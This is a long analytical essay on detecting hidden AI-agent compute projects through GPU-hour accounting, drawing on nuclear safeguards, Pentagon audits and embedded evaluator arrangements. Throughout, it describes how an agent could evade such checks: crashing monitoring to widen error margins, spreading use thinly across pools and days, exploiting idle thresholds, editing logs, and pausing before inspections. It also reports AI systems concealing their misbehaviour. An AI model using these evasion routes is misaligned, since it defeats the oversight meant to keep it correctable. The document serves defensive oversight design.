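The invented company in the compute balance had no explanation for 1% of its GPU-hours. Whether that is worrying depends on how often a gap of that size appears when nobody has hidden anything. The US Defense Department's accounts show how hard it is to interpret a gap without knowing how often innocent ones occur.

### The Pentagon's unexplained adjustments

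The Pentagon has failed nine audits since 2018, when auditors first examined the whole department's accounts. The Straits Times reported that in the latest audit, published on 16 November 2026, 14 of the 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 hold 56% of the department's assets. Congress wants the whole department to pass by the end of 2028.

Each failure was a disclaimer of opinion, meaning the auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the audit for the 2025 financial year. *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), by the department's inspector general (DoW OIG), lists 26 material weaknesses, or gaps in controls serious enough to let a large error go undetected. For example, some assets of the Joint Strike Fighter programme were missing from the official property records.

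A disclaimer does not mean that money is missing, although some published figures suggest it. Accounting Today's *Pentagon racks up $35T in accounting changes in one year* reports that the department made $35 trillion of accounting adjustments in 2019, more than the US economy produced that year. The total is so high because it counts the same money each time accountants move it. A Pentagon spokesman explained that recording $800 million owed to a contractor could take several offsetting entries totaling more than $5 billion. POGO's *Inspector General Finds Army Unable to Account for Trillions in Taxpayer Dollars* gives the same reason for the Army's $6.5 trillion of unsupported adjustments in 2015.

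Many adjustments are routine. If the Army buys weapons from another defence agency, accountants must remove the sale and the purchase from the combined accounts. But some adjustments are what accountants call plugs. GAO's *Actions Needed to Reduce Accounting Adjustments* (2020) describes how the department's finance service replaced the balances that its units reported with the Treasury's balances, without finding out why they differed. It did this about 36,000 times in the last quarter of the 2018 financial year. GAO examined nine of these entries, and the finance service could not show that anyone had investigated any of them.

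Suppose an office's ledger shows $500 million left and the Treasury's shows $480 million. An accountant subtracts $20 million from the office's ledger so that they match. The office may have forgotten to record a payment, or somebody may have stolen the money, but the accounts no longer show the difference that would have prompted someone to ask why.

The auditors found no evidence of fraud in the 2019 audit. But according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management*, the department reported about $10.8 billion of confirmed fraud for the financial years 2017 to 2024, and the full extent of fraud is unknown. The confirmed fraud averages $1.35 billion a year. DoW OIG puts adjustments in the last two quarters of the 2025 financial year alone at more than $859 billion, though it is unclear how many lacked support. A theft of a billion dollars would be easy to miss among adjustments of that size.

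An AI company could create the same problem by changing its job records each month to match the cloud provider's bill. Its books would always balance, because the correction would include any spending by a hidden project.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plants can't make their books balance exactly either, but they have worked out how large a gap should cause alarm. A plant that processes plutonium has powder stuck inside its equipment and liquid in tanks that it can measure only approximately. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Its glossary calls the gap in a plant's books "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

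MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that staff measure at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and then measures 547 kg, its MUF is 3 kg.

If the plant handles only whole items that staff can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the IAEA expects a MUF of zero. Any other figure points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. For powders and liquids it expects some gap, and analysts calculate how large a gap measurement errors alone would typically produce. This is the standard error, written σMUF. If the errors in the four quantities are independent, then:

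σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

If each quantity has a standard error of 2 kg, σMUF is √16, or 4 kg, so a gap of 3 kg would be unremarkable. The IAEA considers a standard error of 1% achievable for a plant that recovers plutonium from used fuel, 0.2% for one that enriches uranium, and 25% for stored waste.

An inspector then has to choose how large a gap triggers an alarm. The sum of many small errors usually follows a bell curve, so an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors will go off 5% of the time when nothing is hidden.

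But a thief who takes exactly 1.645 standard errors' worth will be caught only half the time, because measurement error is equally likely to push the gap above or below the alarm level. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

loss detected 95% of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The 5% and 95% figures are conventions. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical goals of this kind to the IAEA in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

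By this formula, a large plant could lose enough plutonium for many bombs before the accounts showed it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. With a 1% standard error and one stocktake a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium before the accounts could show it with 95% confidence. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb, so this is more than 30 bombs' worth. The agency later stopped using the formula as a standard, and Lyman suggests that it might have done so to conceal how poorly conventional accounting performed.

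### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. By August 2004, a pipe feeding one of its two measuring tanks had started to leak. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that about 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, leaked onto the floor of a closed cell. Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. Nobody stole the material, but for accounting purposes it was missing.

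THORP's staff compared the amount of material that should have been in each batch of fuel with the amount they measured in the plant. In about August 2004 the difference was 0.59%, outside the normal range of ±0.45%, according to Modern Power Systems. Such a small deviation did not concern the safeguards staff, according to the US Department of Energy. The difference came from a leak, which worsened abruptly in January 2005, and in March the difference reached 3%. The company confirmed the leak on 20 April, at least eight months after it began. The plant's safety case had assumed that staff would find any such leak within days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*.

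The accounts still did better than the instruments designed to detect leaks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a gauge in the cell's sump, where leaked liquid collects, had been stuck for some time. When investigators reset it, the reading rose from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. Operators had also failed to act on sump samples that contained uranium.

In February 2005, while the pipe was still leaking, the company described THORP's statistical controls as "the most advanced in the world". It later said that its accounts were not meant to track material in real time. Lyman found this baffling, because in a 2001 paper the company and European inspectors had called the plant's near-real-time accounting fully operational. A prosecution ended in fines of £500,000, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*. In February 2026 ONR (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator, still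 found minor shortfalls in Sellafield's accounting, including quality checks that staff were not carrying out adequately.

The staff's mistake in August 2004 was to decide that the reading was harmless without checking the cell. Their assumption was understandable, because a plant with no leak also occasionally produces a reading slightly outside its normal range. But if someone had tested the gauge that month, they might have found the leak while it was still small.

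### The same calculation for 10,000 GPUs

The nuclear formula also works for the compute balance, which covers 10,000 GPUs and 7.2 million GPU-hours a month. Assume that the standard error is 1% of the total, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and that staff have already corrected the balance for known causes of a gap.

alarm level = 1.645 × 72,000 ≈ 118,000 GPU-hours

95% detection level = 3.29 × 72,000 ≈ 237,000 GPU-hours

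A project of 237,000 GPU-hours would keep about 330 GPUs busy all month. Anything smaller has a better than 5% chance of going unnoticed.

A project that used 100 GPUs all month would take 72,000 GPU-hours, which is one standard error. The alarm would go off only if measurement error added at least another 0.645 standard errors, which happens 26% of the time. The company would miss the project in about three months out of four.

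With that much computing, Anthropic's agents for correcting faulty models could run about 144,000 rounds of training. A hundred-round project would be far too small for any company to find in a monthly total.

The result depends heavily on the standard error. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* illustrates this with pairs of bell curves, one for normal operation and one for a loss. The same loss is much easier to recognise when the curves are narrow, because they overlap less. For the 10,000 GPUs:

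| Standard error | Project detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 100 GPUs in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 GPUs | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 165 GPUs | 64% |
| 1% | 330 GPUs | 26% |
| 2% | 660 GPUs | 13% |
| 5% | 1,650 GPUs | 7% |

An agent could therefore hide more GPU use by making the records less accurate. If it crashed enough monitoring software to double the standard error from 1% to 2%, it could secretly use twice as many GPUs with the same risk of detection. A company should treat a rise in measurement error as a warning, even in months when the balance sets off no alarm.

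The smallest detectable project also grows with the company. At a 1% standard error, it is always about 3.3% of the company's chips, so a company with a million GPUs could easily miss a project using several thousand of them.

### One month or twelve?

Over a year, the 100-GPU project would use 864,000 GPU-hours. Whether the company can detect it depends on how the measurement errors vary from month to month.

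Independent errors partly cancel because some months come out too high and others too low. The standard error of the yearly total is then √12 × 72,000, or about 249,000 GPU-hours. The project is almost 3.5 times that size, so the company would detect it 97% of the time.

But a power meter that reads 1% low in January will probably read 1% low in December. If the same error recurs every month, the total error grows as fast as the project's total power use, and the chance of detection stays at 26% however long the company waits.

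| Errors over twelve months | Standard error of the yearly total (GPU-hours) | Chance of detecting 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each month | 249,000 | 97% |
| Half of the variance recurs, half is independent | 636,000 | 39% |
| The same every month | 864,000 | 26% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, and it is much closer to the bottom row than to the top one because even a modest recurring error removes most of the benefit of waiting.

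Nuclear plants have had this problem for decades. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the gap in the accounts had grown to about 69 kg. Lyman explains that the instrument for measuring the stuck powder had an uncertainty of around 15%, so even if all the missing plutonium was inside the equipment, inspectors could not rule out that someone had taken a bomb's worth. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the gap public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

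A company could try to remove a recurring error by subtracting the average residual from earlier months. This works if the hidden project starts after those months, but if it was already running, its hours are part of the average and the company will subtract them too. It would be safer to find the faulty meter, for example by running a known job on some of the chips and comparing the readings with those from a recently calibrated meter.

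Checking each month separately doesn't solve the problem either. If errors are independent from month to month, twelve monthly checks would have a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm during the project, the same as a single check of the yearly total. But in a year with no project, the monthly checks would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm, compared with 5% for the yearly check.

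### Dividing the cluster into pools

A company can find smaller projects by making a separate balance for each part of the cluster. Suppose it divides the 10,000 GPUs into 100 pools of 100. If the pools' errors are independent and together give the same 1% error for the whole cluster, each pool has a standard error of 7,200 GPU-hours, or 10% of its total. The cluster's percentage is lower because the pools' errors partly cancel when added together.

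If the 100-GPU project takes over an entire pool, its usage now equals ten standard errors, and the company will almost certainly detect it. If the agent instead takes one GPU from each pool, each pool loses only 720 GPU-hours, or a tenth of a standard error. This raises the chance of an alarm in any one pool from 5% to about 6%, which nobody would notice. Adding the pools back together gives the original balance, with its 26% chance of detection.

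With 100 pools, a company that has no hidden project should expect five false alarms every month. It could bring the chance of any false alarm in the whole cluster back to 5% by raising each pool's alarm threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. A project in one pool would then need to use 49 GPUs for a 95% chance of detection. That is still much better than 330 GPUs, but the improvement applies only to projects that stay in one pool.

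If the pools shared an error, such as a faulty setting that made all 100 read 1% low, staff could still spot a pool with an extra loss by comparing it with the others. A project spread evenly over every pool, however, would look just like the faulty setting.

Dividing the month into days has a similar effect. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 GPUs for one day, using 48,000 GPU-hours. A monthly balance would detect this about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent from day to day, a daily balance would detect it about 98% of the time, but would also raise one or two false alarms a month. Daily checks are impractical at a large plutonium plant, where a full stocktake takes about a week, but a data centre can read its meters every second without stopping work.

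The agent can respond by spreading its compute use over time as well as over pools. This limits it to work it can split into small pieces, which usually excludes training a large model because that requires many chips working together.

### Is a 1% error realistic?

Nobody appears to have published a measured error rate for a complete compute balance on a working cluster, so the 1% is an assumption. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) comes closest. It covers 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days, with one reading per second, and separates the energy they used during recorded jobs from the energy they used when no job was assigned to them. But its purpose was to measure wasted energy, and a company would also need to know how large the error in that separation could be. With a 1% standard error, the 95% detection level for that cluster would be about 25 GPUs.

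*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) suggests that some readings could be wrong by far more than 1%. It found, on a university cluster, that a job using only one of an Nvidia A100's 108 processing units can make the standard utilisation reading show 100%. An accountant who relied on this reading would record a full GPU-hour in use, although the other 107 units might be free. A more detailed Nvidia measurement avoids the problem.

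A hidden project can also use computing time that the accounts record as idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) treats a machine as idle if it uses less than 5% of its GPU capacity for 30 minutes. That threshold is sensible for finding wasted machines, but a program could use 4% of each idle chip without crossing it. Across the 720,000 idle GPU-hours in the balance described earlier, the program would gain the equivalent of 28,800 GPU-hours, or 40 GPUs for the month, and none of it would appear in the residual.

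Reserved hours are easier to count than hours in use because the scheduler logs them, so the gap in their accounts should be close to zero, as with the sealed fuel rods. But *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites studies of Alibaba's clusters in which jobs persistently used less than they had reserved. A company's error might therefore be well below 1% for reservations but well above 1% for actual work, and a project hidden inside an approved reservation would affect only the figure for actual work.

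Accounts and access keys are countable too. One administrator account that nobody approved deserves an investigation, and no standard error can explain it away.

A company can estimate its own error by calculating the balance for several months and measuring how much the residual varies. Twelve months of data would give a standard error uncertain by about 20%. The variation would not reveal a constant error, so the company would still need test jobs of known size. Some errors are large and sudden, such as when monitoring software crashes and loses 12,000 GPU-hours at once. The bell curve describes these poorly, so a company with frequent crashes should set its alarm threshold from past residuals.

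### Why most alarms will be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, or how often hidden projects occur, as well as on the false-alarm rate. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real.

Suppose companies carry out 1,000 monthly checks, and ten of them cover months with a hidden project using 330 GPUs. On average, the checks detect 9.5 of the ten projects and raise 49.5 false alarms in the other 990 months, so only 16% of the alarms are real.

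| Months with a 330-GPU project, out of 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

If the ten projects used 100 GPUs each, the checks would detect only 2.6 of them, and 5% of the alarms would be real. Nobody knows the base rate for AI agents, but hidden projects on this scale are probably rare, so the lower rows of the table are more likely to apply.

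A company could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm level. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 90% of the alarms in the middle row would be real, as long as the projects were large enough to be detected 95% of the time. But a project would then have to use about 470 GPUs, instead of 330, to be detected that often.

Lyman, by contrast, argues that nuclear accounting should tolerate more false alarms. People accept them in airport security because a missed attack would be so much worse, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to plutonium. This seems right for a single cluster. One check a month with a 5% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every 20 months, which is a small burden. If the company accepted one every five months, it would have a 56% chance of detecting the 100-GPU project in any month, more than twice the chance at the 5% rate.

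With 100 pools checked daily, staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms may stop looking carefully. METR's staff had learned to ignore warnings in this way before thieves used its API key.

A cheap second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose staff follow up every alarm with a test that also detects 95% of projects and has a 5% false-alarm rate. In the example with ten projects, about nine real alarms and 2.5 false ones would remain, so 78% would be real. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same faulty power meter, they will usually give the same wrong result.

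## Who should keep the records, and who should check them?

All of these calculations assume that the records have not been falsified. An agent that could edit the job log could enter its extra GPU-hours as approved work. The residual would then disappear, so the agent would not need to keep its project below the alarm level. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and advised companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

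### Keeping agents out of the books

Accountants split a purchase into four jobs: approving it, holding the money, recording what happened and checking the record. Separation of duties means giving these jobs to different people, so that a thief needs an accomplice. A company can divide an agent's permissions in the same way. The agent may ask for a server, but a manager approves the request, a separate program holds the password and pays, and the provider sends its bill to someone who had no part in the purchase.

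Agents often hold their own keys. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 API keys in a start-up file on its machine. Maiti's remedy is to keep the keys in a small separate program called a proxy. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which checks the destination and request rate, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent never sees the key, so it can't copy it or give it away. The proxy can also count the requests, which gives the company a usage record that the agent didn't write.

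An agent can still misuse a genuine approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agents can use one approval several times if they retry a task or restart after a crash. In the earlier shop example, an agent that crashed just after buying $75 of packing materials might buy them again, and each payment would match a valid approval. To prevent this, the company has to count each use of an approval and store the count where the agent can't change it.

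Separation also fails if one party controls two of the jobs. If the buying agent and the bookkeeping agent run under the same administrator account, whoever takes over that account can do both jobs.

### Records that are hard to rewrite

People can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or delete old ones. A common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a hash, a code calculated from the entry's contents. Changing even one digit of the entry produces a different hash. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, as in this invented log (real hashes are much longer):

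| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves 500 GPU-hours for job A | None | 7f2 |
| 2 | Job A uses 480 GPU-hours | 7f2 | b91 |
| 3 | Manager approves $75 for order 8821 | b91 | 04d |

If someone changes 480 to 380 in entry 2, that entry gets a new hash, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b91, so a checker can detect the tampering.

Somebody who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries, without leaving a visible break in the chain. To make such changes detectable, the company could send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside auditor, for example once an hour. The auditor would not see the entries but could later prove that the log had changed. To recover the original entries, the company would also need a full copy that neither the agent nor its administrators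 could alter.

Even a perfect log can contain a false invoice. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model write the entries, because the model may misreport what it did. They assume that whoever runs the system won't rewrite the log, and they acknowledge that an agent could still act through a channel nobody records or flood the log with events.

The researchers tested their design on 240 short tasks and planted faults in half of them. Using only a log of the agent's tool calls, they detected 17% of the faulty runs. Using their fuller records, which also show where each instruction came from and which approval covers each action, they detected 98% with no false alarms. Real faults may be harder to catch than ones the researchers designed. They also cite a study of existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included times, so nobody could use those logs for a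 three-way match.

### Asking the bank and counting the chips

Auditors write to a company's bank and ask it to send the balance straight to them. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The banks said the documents describing the accounts were forged.

An auditor of an AI company could ask each cloud provider for every account in the company's name and the machine-hours billed to each. Chip suppliers could confirm how many chips they had delivered. These checks would expose false entries in the company's own records. They would not expose an account that an agent had opened under a stolen identity, and the provider wouldn't know what the approved accounts were for. If the company owns its data centres, the auditor would have no cloud provider to ask, but could still ask the company's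 electricity supplier about its power use.

Physical counts are useful only if they are unannounced. In 1963 lenders discovered that an American company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, had borrowed against storage tanks that contained mostly water. Its staff had deceived inspectors partly by pumping the same oil from tank to tank. An agent that knew an inspection was coming could pause its jobs or move them to other machines, so inspectors should choose chips at random and examine them all at the same time.

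If a project is running on some of the chips, the chance of finding it is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips inspected)^(number of chips the project uses)

Suppose inspectors examine a random sample of 300 of a company's 10,000 GPUs each month. In one inspection, they would have a 95% chance of finding a project that uses 100 GPUs, compared with 26% for the monthly compute balance. They would have a 26% chance of finding a project that uses ten GPUs in one inspection and a 97% chance over twelve. Repeating the inspection helps because each one draws a new random sample, whereas a faulty meter repeats its error every month.

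These figures assume that the project is running during the count and that inspectors recognise any unapproved program they see. Inspectors could easily miss a project that ran inside an approved job.

### AI systems as bookkeepers and auditors

An AI system can read all of the records instead of the sample that a human auditor reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into real systems. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

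The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. But an earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. Anthropic's staff found that set only while gathering files to share with METR. An AI auditor can read every record it receives and still fail to detect that others are missing, so somebody needs a separate list of the records that should exist.

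Auditors also need wide access. Maiti's company used an AI agent called Tony to check the other agents for exposed keys and unsafe settings. Tony could log in to all nine machines. It found four serious problems, and the company fixed them the same day. But Tony was the most valuable target, because an attacker who controlled it would control everything it could reach. The company therefore recorded Tony's actions in a log that Tony could not edit or delete. Maiti also suggests separating the program that looks for problems from the one that fixes them. Similarly, a financial auditor needs to read the ledger but not to write in it.

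It is harder to know how often an AI auditor would share the faults of the agents it checks. Adding a second copy of the same model might help very little, because the same explanations would probably fool both. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which agents recovered worst from tools that returned plausible but false data, because they trusted the output. A doctored ledger is the same kind of data. An invoice could also contain text that the auditor mistakes for an instruction, a weakness that Maiti considers built into language models.

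In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's case that risks from misaligned models are low. Claude may well find errors that people miss in a long document, but by accounting standards it is not an independent reviewer of its own conduct.

Much of the checking needs no AI. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, simple comparisons of codes and permissions found 92% of the faulty runs, and adding checks by a model raised this to 98%. Ordinary software can also subtract approved GPU-hours from the total, and nobody can change its result by persuasion. An AI auditor would be more useful afterwards, for reading the logs related to an unexplained difference.

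### Insiders, assessors, inspectors and whistleblowers

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and security staff | Bills and machine records, every day | Weak: managers can overrule them | Know the company's systems well | Only with the company's permission |
| Embedded outside assessors | Whatever the agreement allows | Moderate: the company can end the agreement | Strong on AI, less so on accounting | Usually yes, after redactions |
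| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Strong against the company, weaker against politicians | Often short of AI specialists | Varies, and often limited by secrecy |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | Strong, but they depend on their employer for a living | Deep but narrow | Possible, at personal risk |

A company's own staff have the best access, but the records are usually divided among teams. The finance team sees the cloud bill and the security team sees the machines, so either team could reconcile its own records and miss discrepancies between the two sets. Staff can also miss failures in systems they know well. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

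Embedded assessors work inside the company but for another organisation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to do this job. Some METR employees have friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. Gyges thinks a legal independence standard like the one for accountants might force METR to withdraw. AI companies have also given METR access and tokens for its research. The most serious objection is that Anthropic could end METR's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

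METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but said that the report had not established this. A captured reviewer would probably have let the report pass. Gyges' point about authority still holds, because METR can publish criticism but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

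Government inspectors can have that authority, but Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that thin staffing and limited expertise already weaken congressional oversight of secret national security work, and that AI makes that oversight harder. The article counts inspectors general and whistleblowers among the necessary checks. Whistleblowers are most useful when everyone else has received the wrong records, but a project run by an AI agent might involve no people who could report it.

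### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in late 2026

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

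Five days later METR published a review that it had written under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, based on examples missing from the public version.

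Two more METR documents followed on 5 November, both based on much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers of American agencies' public accounts learn less, because those agencies can't even reveal whether they have changed a figure.

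OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors. They have narrower tasks:

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Main material it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI | Models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
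| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, their written reasoning, transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December, and Transluce is unusually open about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI isn't paying for the work, but it approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also report which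 requests OpenAI refused.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outsiders the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that matters for whistleblowing, under which Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

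### Does anyone outside check the compute?

OpenAI's published list of what assessors may see includes source code, models, training data and monitoring systems. Neither that list nor Transluce's terms mention compute records, cloud bills or purchases. An assessor might come across a suspicious purchase in a transcript, but would have no total to compare it with.

Anthropic's case is less clear. The company cites compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish and says it is giving evaluators deep access instead, so METR's team may be able to see usage records. But METR's published work at Anthropic concerns misalignment and how much AI speeds up research. No outside assessor has published a reconciliation of either company's compute or spending.

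An accountant checking an AI company's records would want some evidence directly from the cloud provider. In METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, which consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews. Outsiders can also find flaws that insiders missed. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. They could test a compute ledger in much the same way if someone gave them access to one.

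### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring compute records. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute, time and rough amount of energy used for training, and regulators can request the documents. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. That many operations would take about 11 million GPU-hours at the fastest speed Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100. The hypothetical project that used 100 GPUs for a month would use less than 1% of those GPU-hours.

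The Act also mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. According to its preamble, these rules generally don't apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. That leaves out much of the relevant activity, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late.

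California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers internal use. Since January 2026 it has applied its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous channel for their reports. But it doesn't require companies to account for their GPU-hours, so a company that had never found a hidden project in its records would have nothing to report.

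Federal law requires less. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest models and computing clusters, but it never adopted the rule. The 2026 newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* pointed out that no federal framework requires an independent assessment of risks inside AI companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they can back out of a pledge more easily than a legal requirement.

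Financial regulation may do more, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed the documents needed to sell shares to the public. Companies with listed shares must publish audited accounts, and their auditors will examine the cloud bills. But financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and the 100-GPU project would cost only $144,000 a month at $2 per GPU-hour. Auditors could also confirm that every bill was correct without learning what the chips were used for.

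### Trade secrets

Companies object that compute records would help their competitors, who could infer from a sudden rise in training that a new model was coming and roughly how large it was. Anthropic said that its redactions in November removed information that could speed up other AI developers.

This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a checker. The NRO passes its audits every year without publishing its satellite budgets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn which developer's unreleased model they are testing. An auditor of compute could publish the size of the residual as a percentage and whether the company had explained it, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

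Sharing records with an auditor still creates some risk, because attackers may target the auditor. METR reported the theft of its API key and also said that attackers had systematically probed its public systems in 2026, though it believes the probing reached nothing sensitive. The auditor could reduce the risk by reading the records on the company's premises, as embedded assessors already do.

### Cost

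The logs are cheap to store. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million agent runs a day, with 1,000 recorded steps each, would produce about half a terabyte of records daily. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year's records would cost about $3,650 a month. Keeping the full text or screenshots would cost much more.

Investigators cost more than storing the records, because somebody has to follow up every alarm. But their work also finds waste. The invented company with 10,000 GPUs had 720,000 idle GPU-hours in a month, worth $1.44 million at $2 each. If the checks helped it use a tenth of those hours, it would save $144,000 a month, which could pay for several investigators. A small firm with a few rented chips would save much less, and could reasonably settle for spending limits and a monthly review of its bill.

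### Surveillance of staff

Records that connect every GPU-hour to a person also show who works at night and whose experiments fail. Managers could use them to rank researchers. Logs of who opened which file could also help a company identify a whistleblower.

One safeguard is to hide names until checkers have a reason to look. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with coded versions and keeping full transcripts in a restricted store. They also describe a national identity system for agents that divides its data between two public agencies. An investigator must legally compel both agencies to disclose their data before learning who owns an agent. A company could likewise let checkers see job numbers but require a second person's consent to reveal a name.

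Informal research is harder to protect. Scientists often try ideas that nobody has approved, and many would try fewer if they had to justify every run. A company could let each researcher use 50 GPU-hours a month without explanation. But for 1,000 researchers that is 50,000 GPU-hours, about two-thirds of what the 100-GPU project uses in a month, and an agent with access to their accounts could use whatever the researchers didn't. The company would have to decide how much of this freedom to allow, given the gap it leaves in the records.

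### Reports that nobody reads

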